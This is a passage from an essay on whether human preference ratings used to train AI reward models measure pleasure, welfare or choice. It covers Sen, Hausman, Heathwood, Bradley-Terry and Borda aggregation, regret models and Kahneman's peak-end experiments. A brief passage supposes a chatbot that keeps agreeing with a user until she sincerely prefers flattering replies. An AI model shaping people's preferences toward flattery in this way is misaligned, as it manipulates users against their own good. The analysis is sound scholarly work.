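Sen later argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that people have no reason to satisfy even the consistency condition. A polite guest takes nothing if there is only one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple if there are two. She has chosen nothing over an apple in the first case and that same apple over nothing in the second, so she violates the weak axiom, though she isn't confused. The options on offer can also change what a guest believes. She might accept tea from an acquaintance, but go home if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine.

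If a guest takes one of two apples but declines the last one, an economist can make her choices consistent by counting "taking one of two apples" and "taking the last apple" as different options. But any pattern of choices becomes consistent if the options are described finely enough. To decide which differences count, the economist has to know what mattered to the guest, which is a fact about her mind.

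The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that a choice alone does not reveal a preference, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have lived with her, but his choice does not show that he preferred dying to living with her. Similarly, an annotator who is mistaken about a tax rate may rate the wrong answer higher even if she prefers accuracy.

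Hausman set out his alternative in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He takes a preference to be a comparison of options that includes everything the person thinks relevant, such as her pleasure, duties, family and taste. The comparison need not concern her own good. A woman can prefer, all things considered, to give her brother a kidney and still think she will be worse off for it. So for Hausman, welfare does not consist in getting what one prefers. Preferences can still be good evidence of welfare when people are judging what is best for themselves, know the relevant facts and judge well. When Ruth rates the two replies on the night, she may well be thinking of her own good, but she doesn't know how the colleague would respond and is too angry to judge well. The annotator is calmer, but she is not judging what is good for herself.

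### Recent defences of revealed preference

The revealed-preference view still has defenders despite these objections. Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) accepts that an economist must know something about a person's beliefs, but only to describe the options as that person sees them. On this approach, Romeo chose between death and a life without Juliet, and his choice reveals which he preferred. The preference itself can still be a pattern in his choices. The economist does not need to decide whether love, honour or habit moved him, and Thoma sees no reason in the objections to give up that advantage.

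Kate Vredenburgh's *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences* (2020) answers the complaint that if a preference is only a pattern of choices, "she chose it because she preferred it" seems to explain nothing. Vredenburgh replies that a theory can explain by bringing many facts under one description, without naming an inner cause. A single ranking that covers a person's choices at the grocer's, at the bank and at work explains something about each choice.

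Both defences are plausible as accounts of what economists do, and a developer could borrow them. If the aim is only to predict which reply people will mark, a reward model can summarise the pattern in their marks, whatever caused it. But neither defence supports Winch's assumption. The more motives the method covers, including duty and politeness, the less reason there is to think that people are better off whenever they get what they choose.

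### Heathwood on wanting and attraction

A desire theorist can accept Sen's examples and respond that choices reveal the wrong kind of desire. Heathwood begins with a story from Justin Gosling, who longs to go for a walk after a morning's work but instead visits a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He goes with a sinking heart, and says he did not want to visit him at all. A critic says he must have wanted to, since he was free to walk and chose not to. Heathwood thinks both are right, because the critic means wanting in the merely behavioural sense and Gosling means genuine attraction.

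The strength of a behavioural desire depends on which options the person would choose over others, while the strength of an attraction is how much its object appeals to her. Heathwood argues that only attraction bears directly on welfare, because a desire theory that counts only attractions can handle cases that otherwise count against it.

One example resembles Sen's apples. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you say that you are full. You go on craving it all evening but never wish that you had chosen differently. You have made a small sacrifice, and Heathwood's theory implies this because only the pizza appealed to you. A theory that counts behavioural desires implies instead that you served your own interest, since you did what you most wanted to do. Some earlier desire theorists excluded moral desires altogether, but Heathwood does not. On his theory, if your friend's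 enjoyment delights you, or eating the slice would fill you with shame, giving it up may be better for you.

Warren Quinn describes another case, in which an odd state makes a man turn on any radio he sees is off, though he neither enjoys doing so nor looks forward to it. It is hard to believe that turning on each radio makes his life better. Heathwood says the same of Derek Parfit's imagined addict, who takes a harmless drug every morning because of a craving that is neither pleasant nor painful. But if the drug appealed to the addict, he would benefit from it, much as people benefit from discovering a food they come to love.

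Another example is Fred Feldman's Lois, a museum visitor who overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and would pay more to avoid it than to get almost anything else she thinks of that day, so her desire not to be eaten is very strong in the behavioural sense. The desire is satisfied, since there are no dinosaurs left, as she knows. If behavioural desires counted towards welfare in proportion to their strength, overhearing the remark would have done her an enormous amount of good. Heathwood can say that it did her no good, because she cannot feel anything about something so remote.

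The strongest challenge to this argument is the case of a being that has only behavioural desires. It plays chess brilliantly and tries to win, but winning does not attract it and losing does not bother it. Many people feel that a win is still good for it. Heathwood suspects that they are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings, and says that a being with no feelings at all would gain as little from winning as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did. People who do not share Heathwood's intuition have little reason to accept the restriction in this case, even if they accept it for Quinn's man with the radios.

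*Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* defends a similar test, on which a desire matters for welfare if and only if something about its object attracts the person. It argues against Donald Bruckner's requirement that the person also be able to describe the object so that others can see the attraction. Bruckner's test would favour annotators who can justify their choices in writing. Under the attraction test, if someone loves a reply but cannot explain why, that desire counts just as much.

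Marking a reply "much better" shows a strong desire only in the behavioural sense. An annotator might give that mark to a reply that leaves out a dangerous dose without feeling any attraction to it, yet her mark could still be excellent evidence of what is good for the user. In Heathwood's example, a man giving up smoking craves a cigarette for a month but refuses every one because he knows they cause cancer. The month goes badly for him, since not smoking holds no appeal, but his refusals are good evidence of what will be better for him in the long run. The argument therefore excludes choices that hold no appeal from what welfare *is*, but does not show that they are poor evidence of it.

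### Four kinds of subjective welfare

Combining Heathwood's two senses of wanting with pleasure and with judgements of value gives four kinds of subjective welfare, meaning welfare that depends on the person's own point of view.

- *Hedonic states* are feeling good and feeling bad, whether the cause is a warm bath or a success at work.
- *Felt desires* are pulls such as hunger, craving or fear, which draw a person's attention towards something or away from it.
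- *Belief-like preferences* are evaluative judgements, for example that a ten per cent chance of dying tomorrow is better than a lifetime of severe pain.
- *Choice-based preferences* are what a person voluntarily chooses, or would choose.

Annotators are instructed to report a belief-like preference. A user who cannot stop reading may be showing a felt desire. But it is doubtful whether choice-based preferences are a kind of welfare at all. A person with locked-in syndrome can hardly move, so she can choose and carry out very little, yet things can matter to her as much as to anyone. One could count what she would choose if she could move, but then her welfare no longer depends on her actual choices. And if a conscious being made plans and carried them out, but felt nothing and did not believe that anything mattered, it is hard to say what it would lose if someone stopped it.

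This case differs slightly from that of a Vulcan, the philosopher David Chalmers's term for a conscious being that feels no pleasure or pain but can still believe that things matter. Many people think that a Vulcan's life can go well or badly, which Heathwood's theory denies. They might also disagree with him about the chess player, if having and pursuing a goal is already a minimal way of believing that it matters.

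A sceptic could object that the first three kinds are the same thing described in different ways. A felt desire looks a lot like the anticipation of pleasure, and a judgement of value looks like a model of one's own and other people's feelings. Choice would then be the result of all three, and the only one of the four that other people can observe, since even saying "I enjoyed that" is a choice.

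Pleasure, desire and judgements about what is good probably shape one another and usually agree, but they can conflict. An addict may crave a drug that he no longer enjoys and believes he should give up, and some people with depression enjoy a meal when it arrives but are not moved to seek one. A measure of pleasure will therefore sometimes mislead about desire, and vice versa, however closely the two are related. Even if all three were ways for something to appear good, we would still need to know how much of one is worth how much of another, and how to compare two people's judgements. For example, a utilitarian who has helped thousands of strangers and a strict believer in duty who has never told a lie may each judge their own life to be far better than the other's.

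The sceptic's remark about observation matters more for AI training, because pressing a button and typing a comment are both choices. The developer therefore observes a choice even when a feeling or a judgement caused the rating.

### What an informed person would prefer

Many philosophers try to restore the link between preference and welfare by counting only idealised preferences, those a person would have if she knew the facts and reflected on them properly. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and others proposed versions of this. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, which would do him good.

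This seems like the right way to treat Ruth's case. If she knew how her department would react to the message, she would probably prefer the candid reply. A hindsight rating draws on some of that knowledge, but only about what followed from the reply she used. An ideal rater would also know what would have happened if she had used the other reply.

If the information has to be complete, a person comparing possible lives would have to know what each is like from the inside, including those in which she never learned what she now knows. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who took all this in could become so different that her preferences would have no authority over the person she used to be. Railton's version partly answers this objection, because what counts is what the informed Lonnie wants for the actual Lonnie, not for himself. But the informed self may not be sympathetic. David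 Sobel pointed out in 1994 that it might regard the actual person's life as people sometimes regard life after a severe brain injury, and think her better off dead.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why a theory of welfare should idealise desires at all. Reading a watch in good light makes sense because there is a correct time, which the light helps us see. But if a person's desires *create* what is good for her, there is no independent fact for better-informed desires to detect. Heathwood also rejects idealisation, and thinks a theory based on actual desires can handle the cases that seem to call for it. He can say that Lonnie's craving for milk is real and that satisfying it does him a little good, but that the illness and all the desires it frustrates will outweigh that good.

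Nobody can collect ratings from an ideal rater. Researchers can give people more facts, more time or the benefit of hindsight, and some have ranked social media feeds by what users say they would ideally want, but the answers still come from ordinary people. If a model predicts what a rater would prefer under full information, no fully informed version of that rater exists to confirm the prediction. This is a serious problem if ideal preferences are the training target, but much less of one if informed ratings are only evidence of welfare. A hedonist can also prefer informed ratings, because a person who knows the facts is better at predicting what will make her happy.

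Idealisation also assumes that people have settled preferences that better information would reveal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution for cases where people change their minds because they have learned something. They doubt that it works when a person's values themselves change, or when her preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through talking with AI systems. A system may therefore satisfy people's preferences by changing them. If Ruth comes to like agreement because her chatbot always agrees with her, her later ratings will favour flattering replies with increasing sincerity.

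### *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and its critics

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue mainly against a set of views they call preferentist. On these views, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and a system that serves many should satisfy their preferences added together. They argue that "preference" is too thin an idea to support these views. It only ranks one option above another, and can mean a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgement. It also leaves out the reasons for the ranking, such as that a reply is honest or funny, which we would need to predict what the person would prefer in a new case.

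In their view, people first judge options by separate values, then weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. Sometimes people cannot weigh the values against each other. A person choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither better, without finding them equally good. A rating scale with no midpoint, like the one from Anthropic's early work, would still record her as preferring one.

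Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' most important claim about ratings is that annotators are usually not expressing their own preferences. When annotators rate how well a reply follows its instructions, they make what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a goodness-of-a-kind judgement. They judge how good it is *as* a reply, much as a judge at a dog show decides how good a dog is as a spaniel. This judgement doesn't settle whether the reply is good for the user, or good overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that developers misdescribe their own method. In their view, the real target is a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, which a model learns from the ratings.

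They use an invented survey to show what happens when developers confuse these things. Most users in the survey say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers is reasonable if the aim is the users' immediate welfare, but not if the aim is to find out whether the model would be good overall, because nobody asked the users to consider the law or the writers. Harmfulness ratings are even further from welfare. If most annotators fail to notice a certain kind of slur, counting their votes will teach the model that the slur is harmless.

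Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train general-purpose assistants to meet the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate what this ideal requires. They suggest that a good assistant does not pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard, and might dissuade an angry user from harming someone. This ideal would favour the candid reply for Ruth.

This account is convincing for annotators who work from written instructions, though nobody has settled how closely they follow them. It fits users less well, because nobody gives Ruth a standard to apply when she presses a thumb button. The proposal also leaves open what welfare is. A good assistant has to care about what is good for the person it assists, so whoever writes the standard needs a view about what that is.

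Later writers have mostly extended the critique. IEAI (2026), a brief from an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes most widely used AI systems as based on the assumption that following preferences means following values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

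*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, also rejects preferentism, but for a different reason. It argues that a preference can accurately reflect a person's values and still do harm, because coherent and locally legitimate preferences often make societies work badly. It holds that negotiation would not solve this, since people with harmful values would take part and the procedure could end up endorsing those values. The paper instead proposes a fixed minimum standard that no preference can override, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of what people prefer. Some ratings would then be disregarded, however sincere they were. But whoever sets the standard has to justify it, and cannot do so by citing the ratings that meet it.

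## What comparison data can and cannot reveal mathematically

More comparisons let a developer estimate the scores in a reward model more precisely, but they don't show whether those scores measure pleasure, welfare or choice.

### Two raters who give the same labels

Suppose reply A beats reply B by 2 units in pleasure, loses by 1 in welfare and wins by 1 in choice, meaning how strongly the user would pick it for herself. Helen rates by pleasure and welfare, with a weight of 0.5 on each. Tom rates by choice alone, also with a weight of 0.5. The gap between the scores of A and B is then:

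Helen: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

Tom: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.5 gives a 0.62 probability of preferring the higher-scored option. Helen and Tom each prefer A about 62 times in 100, so even a million labels on this pair would not distinguish them.

Another pair of replies can distinguish Helen from Tom. Suppose reply D scores 1 lower than reply E on pleasure, 2 higher on welfare and 1 lower on choice. Helen's gap is again 0.5, but Tom's is now −0.5, so Helen prefers D with probability 0.62 and Tom with probability 0.38.

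This works only if the developer already knows the differences. If she only has a rate of 0.62 on both pairs, the rater could be Helen, or Tom with D ahead of E by 1 in choice. To rule Tom out, she has to measure pleasure, welfare and choice separately from the labels, for example by asking users how they feel as they read, checking on them a month later, and letting them pick which reply to keep.

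Even with those measurements, two pairs are not enough to determine the weights. A rater with weights of 0.4 on pleasure, 0.6 on welfare and 0.3 on choice also gives 0.62 on both pairs. A third pair, equal in pleasure and welfare but differing by 1 in choice, would separate this rater (0.57) from Helen (0.50). Real replies make the weights harder to estimate, because a reply that pleases people often helps them too, and they tend to pick it. When the three differences rise and fall together, the developer needs a great many labels to separate their effects.

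### Raters who use different criteria

Helen and Tom apply the same weights every time, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the criterion varies and nobody records it. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how she read the instructions. They proved that, with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each output by the average probability that raters prefer it to the other outputs.

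In a hypothetical example with three replies, 60 per cent of ratings are based on pleasure, which ranks the replies A, B, C, and 40 per cent are based on welfare, which ranks them B, C, A. B therefore wins every comparison with C, and A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these results, with C set at zero.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
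|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The learned order is B, A, C, which is neither the pleasure order nor the welfare order. This happens because the model has only one number per reply and cannot match all three results. The fit instead makes each reply's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. The fitted scores give a probability of 0.42 that a rater prefers A to B, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The result would be the same if a single rater judged by pleasure 60 per cent of the time and by welfare the rest.

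The order also depends on which replies are compared. If C were removed, A would beat B, even though nobody ranks C first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of sensitivity as a known fault of the Borda count, since adding similar options can change the winner.

It is less clear whether B is a bad winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls the outcome counterintuitive in a similar example, where five people rank colours and red wins although three of them prefer blue. But the Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable. The welfare raters put A last and nobody puts B last, so B looks like a fair compromise between people who want different things. B is harder to defend as a compromise between two readings of the word "better", since nobody decided that pleasure should count for 60 per cent.

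Raters could also exploit the rule. If the pleasure raters falsely marked C above B, their favourite, A, would win with an average of 0.6, ahead of C at 0.5 and B at 0.4. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) suggests that such false reporting matters less when the number of possible outputs is very large. It also notes that voters normally rank every candidate on a short list, whereas each rater sees only a few pairs from an unlimited set of outputs. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any score to any output. It therefore describes the training method's target, which a real reward model may not reach.

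Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the idea on chatbot ratings that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions, one asking for the more helpful and honest reply and the other for the more harmless one. The harmlessness data contained mostly harmful requests, so a reward model could infer the criterion from the request. To prevent this, they had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs, each with a safe reply and a harmful one that someone had tricked a chatbot into writing. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

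Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply. In one version, the reply itself accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness, 77 per cent when all were about harmlessness, and only 53 per cent when the two were mixed. A developer can therefore use the spread to detect that something unrecorded is influencing her raters, but not to identify it, because a split between pleasure and welfare could look just like a split between people who like long answers and people who like short ones.

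### Reward so far, or distance from the best

A rater may also differ from her colleagues in how far ahead she looks. This problem first came up where people compare short clips of behaviour, such as two stretches of a robot's path. Most researchers assumed that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and propose regret as an alternative. If r_1 to r_n are the rewards at each step, and V is the most reward that could still follow from a given position if every later action were the best one, then:

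partial return = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n

regret = V(start) − [r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n + V(end)]

Regret measures how far the actions fell short of the best available ones. Either quantity can replace the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, but regret has to be negated because people are more likely to prefer the clip with lower regret.

Partial return and regret give different predictions in a task where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose two clips start five steps from the goal, and the agent takes two steps toward it in the first clip and two steps away in the second. Both partial returns are −2, so under partial return the predicted probability of preferring each clip is 0.50. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so under regret the predicted probability of preferring the first is 0.98. In another of Knox and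 colleagues' cases, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because its clip ends before the damage.

When outcomes depend on luck, Knox and colleagues judge each action by what it was worth on average rather than by what happened. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return would favour the winning ticket.

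Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on people who played a delivery game, in which a van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller costs for different road surfaces. After learning the game, the players compared pairs of short clips. Excluding players who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret did better but was still far from predicting every choice. The comparison was possible only because the experimenters had set the rewards themselves and taught them to the players, and nobody has such a list of rewards for chatbot replies.

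Partial return can also leave the aim of a task undetermined. If each step earns 1 instead of costing 1, the total for every two-step clip rises by 4, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But the best behaviour changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. Knox and colleagues proved that regret avoids this problem if people judge by regret and the data include every possible comparison.

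For a chatbot, the clip is usually a single reply. If the reward is Ruth's pleasure, the flattering reply has the higher partial return, but also the higher regret if it leads to a long quarrel. A hedonist about welfare could therefore say that a rater who judges by partial return reports momentary pleasure, and one who judges by regret reports what is good for Ruth. But the reward in either formula could be something other than pleasure. Developers need not decide which formula their raters follow, since the main method for training language models on ratings can be derived from either, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which tries to train labellers to follow one of the two formulas.

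Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, add that V depends on what the rater thinks will happen next. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. Someone who expects perfect driving should prefer the cliff road, and someone who expects mistakes should prefer the inland road, even if both want the same thing. In a study, the researchers changed human raters' preferences by changing how capable the raters believed the agent was. An annotator's label on advice to Ruth may likewise depend on whether he imagines her following it calmly or in a rage.

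### What an ordering leaves out

A label that A is better than B also omits how much better A is. Economists call utilities that represent only an order "ordinal" and those that also represent the size of the gaps "cardinal". Knox and colleagues show why this matters with a gamble that has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. On average it is worth 0.5, so it beats a safe option worth 0. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the safe option is better. People rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the ranking alone can't determine whether the gamble is the better choice.

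The same problem arises when developers combine ratings from different people. In a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, reply A is worth 0 to everyone. In one world, reply B is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the other half, which averages 1. In a second world, B is worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, which averages −1. Raters split evenly between A and B in both worlds, so the data are identical. Any method that learns from them must give the same answer in both worlds, and will be wrong about the average in at least one.

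Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons preserve the order of the averages if the hidden variation is independent and follows the same pattern for every output, as it might if raters were merely careless. Comparisons are less likely to preserve that order when a reply matters a great deal to a few people. In the paper's example, most users of a college-advice chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, because it slightly bores them. The information could decide whether the other users can afford to study, but each user's comparison counts equally.

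The Bradley-Terry model seems to offer a way out, because it infers the size of a gap from how often people choose each side. Noise in the ratings then becomes useful, since people make more mistakes when two options are close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) works out how much this helps. It gives an upper limit on the ratio between the best option's average utility and that of the Borda winner:

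[(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))]²

Here β describes how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At β = 1 the limit is about 1.17, so little is lost. At β = 10, when raters almost always pick what they prefer, the limit is about 25. Without such assumptions about the noise, there is no limit.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the noise in people's choices reveals how much better one reply is than another. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preferences come out close to 100 per cent, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each reply.

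### Asking what a better reply is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only orderings can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which reply is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. Their comparison data are the same, so any method will choose the same model for both, and one of them will get the model they like less. Because the proof covers only data that record which reply is better, it does not rule out inferring strength of preference from repeated, noisy choices, which is why their objections to Bradley-Terry matter.

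One proposal is to ask labellers for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better reply instead of the worse one. It uses dollars rather than a five-point scale because a rating of 5 need not be five times as good as a 1. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, assuming that each extra dollar matters equally to the person paying.

Whitfill and Slocum's dataset has more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers. The conversations came from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The labellers named amounts of money but did not pay them, and Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. The labellers reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. On a small shared set, they agreed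 only about 67 per cent of the time. In a high-value example, one reply explained common data structures and the other was just a spreadsheet error message. A low-value example involved two acceptable definitions of "nuclear family", one slightly more formal.

To see whether the amounts improve training, Whitfill and Slocum adapted direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their most direct test, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three requests, and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the model labellers preferred overall in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for training on ordinary comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92 per cent for the amounts and 33 per cent for ordinary comparisons.

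The results with a real chatbot model were more modest. The two methods picked the labellers' preferred reply about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the amount offered, the new method led by 56.7 to 52.8 per cent. It did worse on differences of style, with 55.6 per cent against 66.7, as one would expect if labellers offer little for style. Against GPT-4 on a standard set of requests, it won 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for the other method. Using the amounts seems to direct training toward what labellers consider important, but the evidence comes from one small model and five people.

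Willingness to pay measures choice. It is the price at which a person would keep her money rather than take the better reply, and here it is only what she says she would do. Ruth might offer twenty dollars for the flattering reply at midnight and wish the next morning that she had not. Her offer would show how strongly she wanted the reply, measured by what she would give up for it, but not how much she enjoyed it or whether it did her any good. Pigou's proposal to measure welfare by what people would pay works only if people pay in proportion to the benefit they get.

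Unlike Ruth, the labellers in this dataset were pricing answers to other people's questions, so an offer could reflect what the answer was worth to the labeller, what he thought it was worth to the user, or how important he thought such questions were in general. Dollars also mean different things to rich and poor people. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely those amounts vary. This puts rich and poor labellers on the same scale, but it also puts labellers who care a great deal about the replies on the same scale as those who hardly care at all.

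## Experiments on what people choose, want and enjoy

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of utility. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome gets in a decision, which economists infer from people's choices or from what they will pay. The twenty dollars that Ruth might offer at midnight would count as a measure of it. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an outcome feels, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. In one example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, and the left one shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

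Economists left experienced utility out of their work for two reasons. They thought that feelings couldn't be measured, and that a rational person who cares about how things feel will choose whatever feels best, so her choices already contain the information. Kahneman and colleagues answer the first point by noting that psychologists measure loudness and warmth, which are also private, and that people's reports of them rise with the physical stimulus in much the same way across people. Their experiments address the second point.

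### Adding up moments

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish how a person feels at each moment of an experience, such as a medical procedure or a holiday, from her judgments of the whole experience. *Instant utility* is how good or bad she feels at a given moment, as she reports it then. *Remembered utility* is her evaluation of the whole episode afterwards, and *predicted utility* is what she expects beforehand. *Total utility* is calculated by an observer, rather than reported by anyone, from her moment-by-moment reports and rules about how the episode should be valued.

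The calculation rests on three axioms:

1. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

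where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that rescales the ratings without reversing their order and leaves zero at zero. This is the area under a curve, so duration counts as much as intensity. If a treat gives one minute of strong pleasure and then ten minutes of mild discomfort, the total is positive only if the pleasure, on the rescaled ratings, is more than ten times as strong as the discomfort. The order of the moments makes no difference.

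Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that the order of events can be irrelevant. In his example, John plays football and then has a beer, and rates the match at 6 and the beer at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer at 5 and the match at −3, for a total of 2. Kahneman answers that the axioms are about moments of feeling, not events. The match feels worse after the beer, and the ratings already include that. This answers the example, but it means that nobody can work out the total for an evening from separate ratings of football and beer. Mitrouchev suggests that the order of two events stops mattering only when they are far enough apart in time.

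Mitrouchev also questions whether every moment should count equally. A man might care less about feeling bad on the way to work than about feeling good at home with his cat. Parfit thought such a preference irrational unless the person had a reason for it. His example was someone who is indifferent to any pain that falls on a future Tuesday. Mitrouchev is less sure that people always need a reason.

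Kahneman and colleagues say that their theory applies only where a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility the right standard. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) sets out conditions for that judgement, including that the measure captures everything relevant in the person's experience at the time. A patient who reports only his pain, for example, may leave out his fear. Kahneman later lost confidence in the standard. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said that people want to be satisfied with their lives and with the story they tell about them more than they want to feel happy from moment to moment.

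### Ratings made after an episode

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) studied how people arrive at remembered utility by showing participants sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had two versions, lasting about 45 and 120 seconds. Participants moved a knob while watching to show how they felt, and afterwards rated each film as a whole.

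The average of the most intense moment and the final moment predicted these later ratings well, with correlations of 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the films' length had almost no relation to the ratings (0.06 and −0.02). Kahneman calls the first result the peak-end rule and the second duration neglect.

In a second experiment, participants ranked the films for a tape that other people would watch. For the unpleasant films, their instructions were to keep the viewers' overall discomfort as low as possible. A film's length made no difference to these rankings either, although an extra 75 seconds of an amputation adds to a viewer's discomfort. This task is closer to an annotator's than the first one, because the participants were judging on behalf of strangers.

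The same pattern appeared in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average but varied a good deal (standard deviation 13 minutes). Patients' later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and 0.03 with duration. Doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to duration (a correlation of 0.05).

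These correlations don't show whether people would act on their memories. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested this with cold water. In the short trial, participants kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they kept the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then left it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter raised the temperature to 15°C without telling them. Most people still found the warmer water painful, but less so. Half of the participants did the short trial first, and all of them later chose which trial to repeat.

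Of the 32 participants in the main experiment, 22 (69 per cent) chose to repeat the long trial. All 32 had reported their pain continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, the pain fell by at least two points during the extra half minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these 21 chose the long trial. Only five of the other eleven, whose pain hardly fell, chose it. In a repetition with 37 new people, who did not have to report their pain during the trials, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

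The peak-end rule predicts this choice. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2, or about 6.5, for the long one. But the axioms imply that the long trial cannot be better. Adding 30 neutral seconds with a dry hand to the short trial leaves its total the same, by the first axiom. Replacing those seconds with mild pain cannot raise the total, by the second axiom. This argument doesn't use the third axiom, so someone who shares Mitrouchev's doubts about order can still accept that most participants chose the worse experience.

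The evidence did not support other reasons for choosing the long trial. In interviews, participants did not say that they wanted to test themselves, and all of them took their hands out as soon as they could. They did not enjoy the last half minute, and the relief afterwards was stronger in the short trial. Most could also say correctly which trial had lasted longer. According to Kahneman and colleagues, participants simply compared two memories and picked the one they disliked less.

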